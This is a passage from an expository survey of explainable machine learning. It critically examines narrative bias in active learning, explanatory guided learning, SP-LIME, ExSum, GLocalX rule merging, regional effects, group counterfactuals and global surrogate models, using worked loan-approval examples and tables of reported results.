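Here $x_t$ is the query in round $t$, $L_t$ is the loss of the model in that round, and $R_T$ is the latest model's expected loss over the whole input distribution $P$. If a model was wrong on 5 percent of its queries but is wrong on 40 percent of all inputs, the formula gives −0.35, so overselling produces a negative number. But in their experiments, Popordanoska and colleagues replaced the loss with the F1 score, for which higher is better, and subtracted the test score from the query score, so overselling is positive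 in their results.

### A dataset built to cause confident mistakes

The main demonstration used 1,041 points on a plane. The 100 red points lay in 25 small clusters on a five-by-five grid, and the 941 blue points were spread evenly everywhere else. Training began with five labelled points, two or three of them red, so at least 22 of the clusters started without a labelled example. The model was a support vector machine that classified points mainly by nearby labelled examples, so finding one red cluster did little to help it classify the others.

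Active learning then selected points around the edges of the few red clusters the classifier had already found. *Toward Machine-Guided, Human-Initiated Explanatory Interactive Learning*, an earlier workshop paper by the same researchers, describes how a poor model leads to uninformative queries, which in turn keep the model poor. After 140 queries, active learning had still found only a few of the clusters. A variant that also favoured points typical of the data did no better, because the red clusters were not noticeably denser than their surroundings.

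The classifier eventually learned to handle the areas around the known clusters. Anyone following its predictions and explanations there would have seen it perform well and could easily have concluded that it worked everywhere. More faithful explanations of the same queries would not have revealed the missing clusters. Teso and colleagues cite this work in warning about deceptively optimistic pictures.

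### Letting the supervisor choose the examples

As a remedy, Popordanoska and colleagues propose explanatory guided learning, in which the person chooses the examples. In each round, the algorithm trains the classifier and summarises it with rules taken from a decision tree that imitates it. The person sees each rule with the instances it covers, looks for an instance that the rule gets wrong, and returns it with the correct label for the next round of training.

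One rule for a dataset of hepatitis patients predicted death for anyone aged between 38.5 and 48.5 whose alkaline phosphatase, a liver enzyme, was above 73. A doctor could assess such a rule quickly. There were usually between 5 and 30 rules, compared with hundreds or thousands of instances. The paper argues that showing the rules would not be enough if active learning still chose the queries, because confident mistakes would continue to affect which instances the algorithm selected.

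The method takes more of the supervisor's time and attention. They suggest using it alongside explanatory active learning, for example by showing the rules periodically, when the user asks for them, or when further queries no longer change the model much.

No people took part in the experiments. A program that knew every correct label played the supervisor. It chose rule $i$ with probability

$$P(i)=\frac{e^{\theta m_i}}{\sum_j e^{\theta m_j}}$$

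where $m_i$ is one minus the rule's F1 score against the correct labels, and $\theta$ represents the supervisor's attention. Suppose there are two rules, with $m$ equal to 0.5 and 0.4. At $\theta=100$, the setting for most experiments, the program practically always picks the worse rule. At $\theta=10$ it does so 73 percent of the time and at $\theta=1$ about 52 percent. The program then returned a random mistake from among the instances covered by the chosen rule.

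For one class, F1 combines precision (the share of points labelled red that are red) and recall (the share of red points that the classifier finds):

$$F_1=\frac{2\cdot\text{precision}\cdot\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

Popordanoska and colleagues averaged the scores of the two classes, so that the rare red points counted as much as the blue ones. The table gives their results on the synthetic data, averaged over 100 queries. In guided learning, an existing method, the supervisor supplies an equal number of examples from each class without seeing any explanation.

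| Method | Who chooses the examples | F1 | Narrative bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active learning (uncertain points) | the algorithm | 0.52 | 0.34 |
| Active learning (uncertain and typical points) | the algorithm | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Guided learning | the supervisor, without explanations | 0.47 | 0.06 |
| Explanatory guided learning | the supervisor, with rules | 0.70 | −0.69 |

Active learning did little better than a classifier that labelled every point blue, which would have an F1 of 0.47. Explanatory guided learning did much better, and by 140 queries it had found most of the clusters. Guided learning without explanations often returned red points from clusters that the classifier already recognised, which suggests that the rules helped by directing the simulated supervisor to the other clusters.

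### What the guarantee covers

Popordanoska and colleagues also prove that an ideal supervisor can teach a model through summaries alone, up to a certain error. Let $h$ be the current model, $h^*$ the correct classifier, and $\pi$ the procedure that summarises a model. The two summaries are $g=\pi(h)$ and $g^*=\pi(h^*)$. If $L$ is the share of inputs on which two classifiers disagree, then

$$L(h,h^*)\le L(h,g)+L(g,g^*)+L(g^*,h^*)\le L(g,g^*)+2\rho,\qquad \rho=\max_{h}L\bigl(h,\pi(h)\bigr)$$

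The quantity $\rho$ is the largest gap between any model in the class and its summary. The supervisor sees only $g$, so she can correct only the differences between $g$ and $g^*$. Once she has removed them all, $L(g,g^*)$ is zero, and the model is wrong on at most $2\rho$ of the inputs. One $\rho$ accounts for what the summary of the current model leaves out, and the other for what the ideal summary leaves out. If no summary disagrees with its model on more than 5 percent of inputs, the final error is at most 10 percent.

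The rules in the experiments usually matched the classifier with an F1 above 80 percent. If the worst disagreement were 20 percent, the guarantee would allow an error of 40 percent. That would be a weak guarantee for the synthetic data, where labelling everything blue gives an error of 9.6 percent.

The limit on the number of examples can be loose too. It comes from a 2019 theorem by Dasgupta, Hsu and colleagues, and with probability at least $1-\delta$ the expected number is at most

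$$\bigl(1+|S|\log_2 2|X|\bigr)\Bigl(\ln|G|+\ln\tfrac1\delta\Bigr)$$

where $|S|$ is the number of examples in the best possible training set for teaching $g^*$, $|X|$ the number of instances and $|G|$ the number of possible summaries. With 10, 1,000 and 500 respectively, and 95 percent confidence, the limit is about 1,020 examples, which is more than there are instances. The proof also assumes a supervisor who can recognise every difference between the current summary and the ideal one.

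### Why the bias scores are hard to compare

In explanatory guided learning, the simulated supervisor deliberately looks for mistakes, so the model's score on the chosen examples is close to zero and the narrative bias is close to minus the test score. The bias matches minus the test score exactly in 18 of the study's 31 datasets, which include modified versions. On Australian credit approvals, for instance, F1 was 0.83 and the bias −0.83, so someone who judged that classifier only by the chosen examples would think it was always wrong. The narrative bias of −0.69 therefore does not mean that explanatory guided learning gives a more accurate impression of the model.

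Popordanoska and colleagues acknowledge that a low score for their method means only that the rules are useful for finding bad mistakes. For calibrated trust, the ideal bias is zero. Their users would also see the rules, which might give them a fair impression of the model, but the score doesn't measure this.

The positive scores for active learning could also come from the way F1 is computed. Each round has one query, so if F1 is computed on that query alone, it is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. Averaged over many rounds, this is accuracy, while the test score gives the rare red points half the total weight. A classifier that labelled everything blue would be right on 90 percent of randomly chosen queries but have a test F1 of 0.47. The difference is a narrative bias of 0.43, without any selection of flattering cases. If half the queries were red, the bias would be 0.03,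 close to the 0.06 measured for guided learning.

On this reading, the classifier trained by uncertainty sampling was right on about 86 percent of its queries. A classifier that labelled every point blue would be right more often than that on the whole dataset. The queries would then have exaggerated how well the classifier found red points, though not necessarily its accuracy. This still matters if the red points are, say, fraudulent applications. But the best evidence of a coverage gap is the location of the queries, which doesn't depend on a scoring method.

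A simpler remedy for part of the problem is to show users the model's score on held-out labelled instances. *Toward Machine-Guided, Human-Initiated Explanatory Interactive Learning* objects that such a score doesn't give the same information as a global explanation. From an F1 of 0.52, a user would indeed learn that the classifier was poor, but not where it failed. The score would still correct her overall impression, which is all that narrative bias measures. However, when labels are expensive, it may be hard to spare any for a held-out set.

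### Results on real data

On real data, active learning usually made the model look worse than it was. Popordanoska and colleagues tested 15 real datasets, and uncertainty sampling had a negative bias on 12 of them. Its largest positive bias was only 0.08. An algorithm that selects doubtful instances shows the user unusually many mistakes, which explains the negative bias. Explanatory active learning therefore doesn't always make a model look better than it is, and the risk depends on how many confident mistakes the model makes.

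To create confident mistakes, the researchers divided each dataset into 100 clusters, reversed the labels in 10 of them, and gave the altered instances 25 times the normal weight. Guided learning and both kinds of active learning then had a positive bias on all 15 datasets. Explanatory guided learning had a negative bias on 13 datasets and a positive bias on the other two, at 4.04 and 2.15. The highest bias was 17.89, for guided learning on a breast cancer dataset. Two ordinary F1 scores cannot differ by more than 1, so the extra weights probably entered the calculation. The signs of these biases suggest that planting confident mistakes reversed the usual direction, but their sizes cannot be read as differences in F1.

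The gains in model performance were much smaller than on the synthetic data. Explanatory guided learning had the best or joint best F1 on 8 of the 15 original datasets and 7 of the 15 modified ones. It never beat the best of the three alternatives by more than 0.04, and it trailed it by as much as 0.08. On German credit records it scored 0.53, while guided learning and one form of active learning scored 0.59.

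Less attentive simulated supervisors did nearly as well on the synthetic data and on a dataset of banknotes, and better on the German credit records. These results don't show that the method would work with inattentive people, because lowering $\theta$ only makes the simulated supervisor worse at choosing a rule. It still finds a mistake whenever one exists and always labels it correctly, whereas a tired loan officer might return an instance that the model had right.

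### Tests with human supervisors

In *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)*, Ghai, Liao and colleagues (2020) had 36 people recruited online help train a model to predict whether a person's income was above $80,000. One group of 12 saw only the queries, another also saw the model's predictions, and a third saw the predictions with a chart of the features behind each one. Everyone answered 20 queries from a model early in training and 20 from one that had already received 200 correct labels and was about 80 percent accurate.

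Participants rated how much they would trust each model in use, from 1 to 5. With explanations, the average rating was 2.42 for the early model and 2.99 for the late one. Without predictions or explanations, the averages were 3.14 and 3.00. Explanations therefore helped people tell the weak early model from the better late one, mainly by lowering their trust in the early one. But they made people who knew less about incomes more likely to accept wrong predictions, although they helped those who knew more.

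This is encouraging evidence about trust in a model overall, but it doesn't address the coverage gap. The model was a logistic regression, in which each feature has the same weight for every person, so an explanation of one query gives information about all the others. A model with confident mistakes in separate regions would be a harder test. The simulated supervisors also made no labelling errors, whereas Ghai and colleagues found that people labelled only 54 to 59 percent of the late model's queries correctly, because uncertainty sampling had left the difficult cases.

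Other researchers have asked people to search directly for a model's confident mistakes. In *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost challenged workers to find a model's unknown unknowns. The closest approach to explanatory guided learning is Vandenhof and Law's *Contradict the Machine*, which came a year before it. They showed crowd workers rules that approximated a model's high-confidence predictions and asked them to create instances that contradicted the rules. Neither task measures whether someone who has read the rules trusts the model in the right places.

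*Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data* (2024) extends the search for confident mistakes to text. It reports that training on targeted synthetic examples reduced high-confidence misclassifications. This improves the model but does not show what its users believe about it.

*Do Not Trust a Model Because It is Confident* (2022) studied models that predict which students will succeed in online courses. It found that making instructors aware of unknown unknowns, which are mistakes a model makes with high confidence, increased their reported trust and confidence. This is surprising. The higher trust could be justified if the instructors learned which predictions to doubt and so felt safer relying on the rest, but a rise in reported trust doesn't show that they did.

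Teso and colleagues note that many recent studies of learning through explanations still use simulated users, because experiments with people are hard to design and organise and a system may not be able to incorporate their feedback quickly enough.

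## Explanations that cover sets of inputs

Explanatory guided learning gives the supervisor rules that each apply to many inputs. Other methods also explain more than one instance but less than the whole model. Some select a few representative instances, while others describe a set of inputs directly.

All these methods trade coverage against validity, the share of covered inputs for which a statement is true. Take "each year adds one point" in the age model, with applicants spread evenly from 20 to 70. If the lender limits the statement to ages 20 to 45, it covers half the applicants and is true of them all. Extending it to age 50 raises coverage to 60 percent but lowers validity to 83 percent. If it covers everyone, it is true of only half. A vaguer statement, such as "each year changes the score by at most one point", is true of everyone, but an applicant can't learn from it whether being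 older would help her. Teso and colleagues list design principles that explanations should not oversimplify the model, omit anything important or overwhelm the user, and they acknowledge a tension between these principles.

### Choosing which instances to explain

The simplest approach keeps the local explanations as they are and chooses the instances carefully. Ribeiro and colleagues included a method for this, SP-LIME (the SP stands for "submodular pick"), in the paper that introduced LIME. It first runs LIME on every instance in a collection and records the results in a table $W$, where $W_{ij}$ is the size of feature $j$'s weight in the explanation of instance $i$, ignoring its sign. For text, a feature's importance $I_j$ is the square root of its column total. The method then looks for a set $V$ of at most $B$ instances, where $B$ is the number a person is willing to read, that maximises

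$$c(V)=\sum_{j}\mathbf 1\bigl[\,W_{ij}>0\text{ for some } i\in V\,\bigr]\;I_j,\qquad I_j=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i W_{ij}}$$

Ribeiro and colleagues call $c$ coverage, but it measures how many important features appear in the chosen explanations, not how many inputs those explanations apply to. Finding the best set of instances is computationally hard, so SP-LIME picks them one at a time, each time choosing the one that adds most to $c$. This greedy method is guaranteed to reach at least $1-1/e$, or about 63 percent, of the best possible value.

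Suppose a lender's model uses age, income and debt, and LIME has explained the model's predictions for four applications. A 1 means that the feature appears in the explanation for that application.

| Applicant | Age | Income | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30-year-old | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 40-year-old | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 65-year-old | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 35-year-old | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Importance | 1.73 | 1.41 | 1 |

With a budget of two, SP-LIME can start with the 30-year-old, whose explanation adds 3.15 to the coverage score. The 40-year-old and the 65-year-old would then add nothing, because their explanations include only features already in the first. The 35-year-old adds 1, so SP-LIME picks him next, and the two explanations together include all three features. A random pair would include all three only a third of the time.

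But the 65-year-old may be the applicant the supervisor most needs to see. If age counts against him and in favour of the other two, the table doesn't show the difference, because it omits the signs of the weights. Even with a budget of three, SP-LIME would not favour him over the 40-year-old. In the original age model, where age is the only feature, one explanation gives the highest possible $c$, so adding an applicant from the side where the score falls would not increase it. SP-LIME also does not consider whether the model's predictions are right, and it gives little importance to a feature that matters for only a few inputs.

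Ribeiro and colleagues first tested SP-LIME with simulated users, who had to choose the better of two random forests. The forests were equally accurate on validation data, but their accuracy on test data differed by at least five percentage points. Ten artificial features were related to the label in the training and validation data but not in the test data. The simulated users distrusted any artificial feature that appeared in the explanations and preferred the forest that relied less on those features. Across 800 runs, they chose the better forest more often when SP-LIME selected the instances to explain than when the instances were selected at random, especially if they saw only a few.

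SP-LIME also chose the more helpful posts in the experiment with two newsgroup classifiers, which had 100 people in each condition. In a further experiment, ten people tried to repair the worse classifier. Each read explanations of ten posts and marked words that the classifier should ignore. The researchers retrained a classifier for each person, showed each new classifier to five more people, and repeated this step, which produced 250 classifiers. When SP-LIME chose the posts, people removed an average of 200 words over each series of retrainings, compared with 157 under random selection, and the resulting classifiers were more accurate on web pages from outside the collection.

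SP-LIME had an advantage in all these tests because the faults involved features that appeared in many inputs. For example, each artificial feature occurred in 10 percent of the training examples of one class and 20 percent of the other. The results support using SP-LIME to find widespread reliance on the wrong features, but they don't show that it would find a small group of applicants for whom an ordinary feature has the wrong effect.

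### Rules that state their scope

Readers have to generalise for themselves even from well-chosen explanations. *ExSum* (Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah, 2022) presents a way to check such generalisations. Its main example is a neural network that classifies the sentiment of sentences from film reviews with 95.6 percent accuracy. In one sentence, "memorable" had a SHAP value of 0.48, on a scale from −1 to 1, and "for" had one close to zero. A reader might conclude that the model gives a lot of weight to very positive words and ignores words like "for".

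To test such a conclusion, ExSum requires the reader to state it as a rule with two parts. The first part, $a$, specifies which words the rule applies to, and the second, $b$, gives the range in which their attributions should fall. Let $U$ be a random word from a random sentence, and $e(U)$ its attribution. The rule's coverage $\kappa$, validity $\nu$ and sharpness $\sigma$ are

$$\kappa=\Pr[a(U)=1],\qquad \nu=\Pr\bigl[e(U)\in b(U)\,\big|\,a(U)=1\bigr],\qquad \sigma=\mathbb E\bigl[1-P_E(b(U))\,\big|\,a(U)=1\bigr]$$

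Here $P_E(b)$ is the share of all attributions in the data that fall in the range $b$. (The full definition also adjusts for attribution values that recur exactly.) Sharpness is high when the range excludes most attributions. Without sharpness, a rule could achieve perfect validity by allowing every value from −1 to 1.

The conclusion about positive words becomes the rule "words more positive than 'memorable' have SHAP values between 0.48 and 1". It covers 1.6 percent of the words in the data with a sharpness of 99.8 percent, but it is valid only 3.1 percent of the time. To reach a validity of about 90 percent, Zhou and colleagues had to widen the range to between −0.01 and 1, which lowered sharpness to 28.6 percent. The conclusion about unimportant words was also unreliable, since only 64 percent of stop words, such as "the" and "of", had attributions between −0.05 and 0.05.

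Zhou and colleagues then examined how people might generalise from 1, 10 or 30 explained sentences. They used no human participants, but wrote three procedures that imitate common habits and checked the resulting rules on 1,910 other sentences. The first procedure starts with a belief, such as that stop words hardly matter, and adjusts it to fit the examples. The second takes the range containing the middle 90 percent of the attributions in the examples for a type of word. The third makes a separate rule for every word in the examples. The table shows the validity of the rules drawn from ten sentences.

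| Conclusion drawn from ten sentences | Random sentences | Sentences chosen by submodular pick |
|---|---|---|
| Prior belief about positive words | 71% | 61% |
| Prior belief about stop words | 56% | 47% |
| Observed range for positive words | 75% | 78% |
| Observed range for stop words | 84% | 72% |
| Separate rule for each word | 68% | 66% |

The 84 percent for stop words is not much higher than chance. That rule's sharpness was only 25 percent, so an attribution picked at random from the whole dataset would fall within its range about three quarters of the time. Conclusions drawn from a single random sentence were valid much less often, and their validity varied widely. For positive words, the range observed in one sentence was valid 45 percent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 32 points.

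Submodular pick usually lowered validity. It chose sentences with more varied words, so the separate rules covered 49 percent of words, compared with 41 percent for random sentences. But Zhou and colleagues found that it under-represented common words, which make up much of any new text. A selection that helps find suspicious features can therefore give a poor idea of the model's typical behaviour. A supervisor who wants to study both would need two selections, or a random sample alongside the chosen cases.

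Zhou and colleagues also spent about three hours writing a better set of rules by hand, using 300 sentences and software that adjusted the ranges. Nine rules together covered every word, with a validity of 89.4 percent on the other sentences. Their average sharpness was 26.2 percent, so a random attribution would fit about 74 percent of the time. Zhou and colleagues call this a crude understanding that misses many subtleties. By comparison, making a separate rule for each word in 30 sentences produced more than 500 rules, and similar words had very different ranges.

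Writing the rules revealed that stop words sometimes had more influence than strongly emotional words and tended to have positive attributions. A few examples could easily have hidden this pattern. Zhou and colleagues interpret it as a bias against ungrammatical sentences. SHAP hides words to measure their effect, and the model scored the resulting sentences more negatively because they were ungrammatical.

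Even a perfect ExSum rule predicts attributions, not the model's outputs. For example, even if the 30-year-old knows her correct SHAP value of −2.5, she can't tell from it whether another year would help.

### Merging local rules

Rules about outputs avoid that limit. *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems* (Pedreschi, 2018) proposed a "local-first" approach that explains individual decisions with rules and then merges the rules into a larger account. *GLocalX* (Setzu, Guidotti and colleagues, 2021) turned this into an algorithm that merges rules from LORE. To produce a rule for an instance, LORE generates inputs around it, fits a small decision tree to the model's outputs on those inputs, and reads the rule off the tree.

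GLocalX begins with one local rule per explained instance and treats each as a separate group. It then repeats these steps:

1. It finds the two groups that cover the most similar sets of inputs, dividing the number of inputs they share by the number that at least one of them covers.
2. It merges the two groups, widening rules that agree and trimming rules that conflict.
3. It keeps the merged group if it scores at least as well as the original pair on a criterion that rewards fidelity and penalises long rules. Otherwise, it tries the next most similar pair.

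The process stops when no merge passes the test. GLocalX then discards the rules with the lowest fidelity.

Widening a rule creates a risk of extrapolation error. In one of the paper's examples, one rule refuses loans to office clerks aged 50 or over, and another refuses them to office clerks aged 40 or over who ask for more than 5,000. GLocalX joins the rules by taking the wider age range and dropping the condition on the amount, because only one rule has it. (The paper's merged rule also drops the job condition, although the paper's formal definition would keep it because both rules share it.) The new rule covers a 42-year-old clerk who asks for 3,000, although neither original rule applied to her. Only the test on data can detect whether the model treats her differently, and only if the data include people like her.

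Trimming instead shrinks the set of inputs a rule covers. In the talk *GLocalX and the Local to Global explanation paradigm*, Setzu gives the example of a rule for ages 30 to 40 that conflicts with a less faithful one for ages 20 to 35. GLocalX keeps the first rule and cuts the second back to ages 20 to 30. When rules involve several features, the cut can remove more than the overlap and leave some inputs without a rule. GLocalX assigns these inputs the majority outcome by default.

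Setzu and colleagues tested the method on eight models trained on four datasets about income, reoffending, credit and tax fraud. Setzu's talk gives these averages:

| Explanation | Fidelity | Number of rules | Conditions per rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the local rules, unmerged | 76.8% | 2,660 | 4.1 |
| GLocalX | 85.1% | 8.5 | 4.3 |
| Pruned decision tree | 85.5% | 29 | 2.6 |
| Full decision tree | 87.5% | 1,037 | 6.6 |

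Researchers trained the two trees directly on the model's outputs, as surrogates for the whole model. GLocalX has 2.4 points less fidelity than the full tree but less than a hundredth as many rules. Its advantage over the pruned tree is smaller, because that tree matches the models as well as GLocalX does and its 29 rules are shorter.

For a random forest that predicted reoffending, 1,515 local rules together matched the model's predictions on 65.8 percent of new cases, while six merged rules matched them on 87.0 percent. Reading many more local rules would not by itself have given a user an accurate picture of the model. Some of the failure probably comes from applying rules outside the neighbourhoods that produced them, though conflicts between rules and the default outcome may also contribute.

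Whether a fidelity of 85 percent is high depends on how often the model gives its most common output and on how many of the correct predictions came from the default rather than a rule.

Merged rules can also overlap. One of the six rules for the random forest predicts that a man under 45 with at least four previous offences will not reoffend. Another predicts that anyone whose past time in prison is below 8 will reoffend (the paper gives no unit). A 30-year-old man with five previous offences and no time in prison satisfies both. GLocalX applies the more accurate rule, but a reader who has only the rules can't tell which is more accurate. The paper may have swapped the two outcomes when printing the rules, since it reports that the people these rules predict will reoffend average 9.89 previous offences, compared with 2.75 for the others.

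More recent methods try to limit or avoid the widening. *CFIRE* (2025) also builds rules from local explanations, but each rule covers only the smallest box that contains its examples. This is more cautious, but a box can still include cases that the model treats differently. In the age model, the smallest box around refused applicants aged 30 and 60 also contains everyone the lender approves. *CFIRE* reports tests on 50 accurate models per task, to check that the method works equally well on models that perform the same but may differ internally.

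*ExplainReduce* (2025) leaves the local models unchanged and selects a small number of them to represent the rest. It counts an input as covered if at least one selected model predicts the output to within a chosen error. A small selection covered about as many inputs as the full collection. On a dataset of incomes, a single linear model for everyone covered only about 60 percent of inputs.

Merging local explanations can weaken their guarantees. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) studies models that classify the nodes of a network, such as papers linked by citations. It derives rules for the whole model from explanations that are guaranteed for individual nodes. The guarantees don't carry over to these rules, so the evidence for them is their measured fidelity to the model. On one citation dataset, 77 rules matched the model on 90.7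 percent of nodes, while an earlier method needed 318 rules to reach 78.6 percent.

### Splitting the inputs into regions

Regional effect methods look for groups of inputs within which a feature has a similar effect. In the age model, the gradient is +1 for half the applicants and −1 for the other half, so the average of zero describes none of them. We can instead split the applicants at some age and measure how much the gradient varies within each group. Without a split, the variance is 1. Splitting at 40 lowers the average variance to one third, because applicants aged 40 to 45 are still grouped with older applicants, whose scores fall with age. Splitting at 45 lowers it to zero and correctly shows that each year adds one point up to age 45 and subtracts one after that.

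Unlike the two local explanations at ages 30 and 60, these statements rule out the model that caps every score at 12, because that model's score stays flat between ages 32 and 58.

*Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023) introduced GADGET, a general method that works with curves as well as single numbers. It looks for interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on another. One curve it can use is partial dependence, which plots the model's average output as one feature changes for everyone while the other features keep their actual values. For the age model, this curve already rises to 45 and then falls, so there would be no reason for GADGET to split it.

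Suppose that each year of age adds a point to the model's score for homeowners and subtracts one for tenants, and that half the applicants own their homes. The partial dependence curve for age is then flat, as if age made no difference. Splitting the applicants by housing gives one rising line and one falling line, both correct. The 2023 paper calls the error in the flat curve "aggregation bias" and lists finding bias within subgroups as one use of the method.

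GADGET works well only if the interactions are "not overly local". A few regions can describe a model whose behaviour changes at age 45 or between owners and tenants, but a classifier with 25 small, scattered clusters, like the one in the simulations by Popordanoska and colleagues, would need a separate region for nearly every cluster. A lender that retrains its model also has to recalculate the regions, because another model trained for the same task can learn different effects.

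### Counterfactuals for groups

A single counterfactual can also cover several instances. Warren, Keane and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Groups of Instances Counterfactually for XAI*, took the idea from focus groups with dairy farmers. The farmers saw predictions that several similar cows would fall ill, and a separate counterfactual for each cow made a common cause hard to see. The farmers thought a shared target, such as the same lower cell count for every cow, would be more informative about the herd.

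The algorithm takes an instance and its nearest neighbours with the same output, five instances in all. It generates a separate counterfactual for each and identifies the features that these change most often. It then takes values for those features from real cases with the opposite output, substitutes them into all five instances, and selects the values that reverse the model's output for the most instances. In the paper's example, a model predicts that Tom, Mary and Joe each earn less than $50,000. Separate counterfactuals change their weekly working hours to 50, 62 and 45, while the group counterfactual uses 50 hours for all three.

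The researchers tested this on 207 people. Each participant predicted the income class of 40 individuals and, after each answer, saw the model's output with a counterfactual. Some participants saw separate counterfactuals, some saw group counterfactuals, and the rest saw group counterfactuals with a hint that each individual belonged to a group with similar characteristics. All participants then predicted the model's outputs for 40 new individuals without explanations or feedback.

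| | Separate counterfactuals | Group counterfactuals | Group counterfactuals with hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions on new individuals | 81.6% | 83.9% | 83.2% |
| Trust in the system (summed ratings) | 24.3 | 24.8 | 25.9 |

The evidence for group counterfactuals is weaker than the "modest but definite improvements" that Warren and colleagues conclude they bring. The type of explanation had no significant overall effect on accuracy (p = 0.84) or trust (p = 0.23). The advantage of group over separate counterfactuals is 2.3 points (95 percent confidence interval roughly −0.9 to 5.5). The positive conclusion relies on a different test, for a rising trend across the three conditions in a predicted order. That test was significant for accuracy (p = 0.013), even though average accuracy was slightly lower with the hint than without it.

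Warren and colleagues point out that participants were already right about 80 percent of the time during training, which left little room for improvement. All three groups did better on the new individuals, by 3.4 points on average. Since everyone received explanations and feedback, the study can't show that the explanations caused the improvement.

The choice of cases also limits what the study implies about trust. The model's overall accuracy was 87.4 percent, but Warren and colleagues used only individuals it had classified correctly, so participants saw 40 correct outputs and no mistakes. If their trust matched what they saw, it was too high, and they could not have discovered this from a group counterfactual.

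Warren and colleagues also suggest showing the members of a group one after another, because accuracy was higher for groups whose members appeared close together. The correlation between accuracy and the size of the gaps was strongest with the hint, at −0.69. But each correlation is based on only eight groups, so even the strongest is not statistically significant.

A group counterfactual holds for the members on which the algorithm has checked it. It doesn't identify what they have in common, so it gives no information about a sixth person. The hint didn't provide this information either, because it mentioned similar characteristics without naming them. Warren and colleagues describe an alternative, Rawal and Lakkaraju's AReS, which produces counterfactual rules for named subgroups. It might show, for example, that foreign workers would have to earn 20 percent more to get a loan and other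 applicants only 5 percent more. In a study with 21 people, these rules appeared to help developers find bias, though Warren and colleagues doubt that the study was large enough.

### Recognising the set and testing the claim

A set-level explanation helps with a new case only if the reader can tell whether the case belongs to the set. This is easy for a set like "applicants aged 20 to 45". ExSum's rule for positive words depends on a sentiment score that came with the dataset, so a reader would need that score, or a good estimate of it, for every new word. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that people have to define such features for each task, and that the rules are worse if an important feature is missing.

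When a program matches local models to inputs, it is easy to overlook that a person may not know which model applies. By the measure in *ExplainReduce*, two local models, $a-20$ and $70-a$, cover the whole age model, since one of them is always exactly right. But they give a 60-year-old 40 points and 10 points respectively. An officer who has both formulas but doesn't know that the second applies from age 45 can't tell whether the lender will approve the applicant. The user study of anchors suggests that stating clearly which inputs an explanation covers may help.

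Even if the reader can recognise the set, the statement's validity is known only for the data on which it was measured. At the branch near the university, "each year adds one point for every applicant" has 100 percent coverage and validity, because nobody there is over 45. If the lender uses the same statement at a branch with applicants spread evenly from 20 to 70, its validity falls to 50 percent. "Each year adds one point for applicants aged 20 to 45" fits the university data equally well and remains true at the other branch, though its coverage there falls to 50 percent. A cautious author should therefore limit a statement to the range in the data, even when a broader one scores just as well.

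Narrow rules are harder to test. In a sample of 1,000 applicants, a rule that covers 3 percent of the population applies to about 30 people. Even if it holds for all 30, the true failure rate could be nearly 10 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Splitting a rule into narrower, more accurate rules can raise measured validity while leaving less evidence for each one.

A rule with high average validity can also fail for every member of some group, just as an anchor with high precision can have exceptions anywhere among the inputs it covers. Reporting validity separately for each type of applicant would reveal such a group only if it were one of those types.

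A developer who attests that an explanation is stable within a radius makes a stronger claim, because it applies to every input in that region, including inputs missing from the sample. Without such an attestation, the lender can still publish the number and ages of the applicants on whom it tested each rule. The officer would then see that none of them was over 45.

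## Explanations of the whole model

Set-level explanations hold for only some inputs. A global explanation is meant to describe the model on every input it is likely to receive, so a reader should not have to extrapolate. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) consider local explanations useful to someone who plans to review every decision, and global ones useful to someone who has to validate a model before it makes decisions unsupervised. The person validating the model relies more on the explanation, because nobody will check the individual decisions later.

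### Fitting one simple model to a complex one

Merging local rules, as GLocalX does, is one way to build a global explanation. A more direct way is to fit a global surrogate, a small decision tree or rule set that imitates the model over its whole input distribution. *Machine Guides, Human Supervises*, which used such a surrogate to guide its simulated supervisor, defines it as the solution to

$$\hat g=\underset{g\in G}{\arg\min}\;\;\mathbb E_{x\sim P}\bigl[\ell\bigl(f(x),g(x)\bigr)\bigr]+\lambda\,\Omega(g)$$

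The loss $\ell$ measures how far the surrogate $g$ and the model $f$ disagree on one input. For yes-or-no decisions, it can be 1 if they differ and 0 if they agree. As in LIME's objective, $\Omega(g)$ measures complexity, and $\lambda$ sets how much disagreement the analyst will accept for a simpler explanation. But this objective weights inputs by how common they are in the distribution $P$, not by how close they are to one instance. In practice, the analyst averages over a sample because $P$ is not known exactly.

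In the age model, the lender approves applicants aged 35 to 55. Suppose ages are evenly spread from 20 to 70 and complexity is the number of splits in a decision tree. Three candidate surrogates then have these totals:

| Surrogate | Decisions it gets wrong | Splits | Total with λ = 0.15 | Total with λ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse everyone | 40% | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Approve from age 35 | 30% | 1 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
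| Approve from 35 to 55 | 0% | 2 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

The analyst gets the exact rule with the lower penalty, but with the higher one the best surrogate is "refuse everyone", which does not show that the lender approves anybody.

Global explanations already take more effort to understand than local ones, and a more complex surrogate adds to that effort. *Machine Guides, Human Supervises* suggests starting with coarse rules and letting users refine them in regions that look suspicious. This helps only if the coarse rules make the regions that need refinement look suspicious.

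### What an average hides

The first term in the objective is an average, so a good score doesn't imply good agreement everywhere. Suppose a surrogate has an overall fidelity of $F$, and all its mistakes fall within a group that makes up a share $p$ of the inputs. Its fidelity for that group is then

$$\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{1-F}{p}\right)$$

A tree that agrees with the model on 95 percent of inputs can still disagree with it on every member of a group that makes up 5 percent of inputs, half of a group that makes up 10 percent, or a fifth of a group that makes up 25 percent.

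The group that a surrogate neglects may be the one that matters most. If a lender's model refuses 5 percent of applicants, a surrogate that approves everybody has a fidelity of 95 percent but is wrong about every applicant the model refuses. The complexity penalty also favours this surrogate, because no surrogate is simpler.

In *REASONX*, State, Ruggieri and Turini (2026) measured the fidelity of surrogate trees with at most three successive splits. They fitted one tree to imitate a classifier everywhere, and separate trees to imitate it near each of 100 test cases.

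| Dataset | One tree for the whole model | Separate tree near each case |
|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 92.1% | 94.6% |
| South German Credit | 76.7% | 95.2% |
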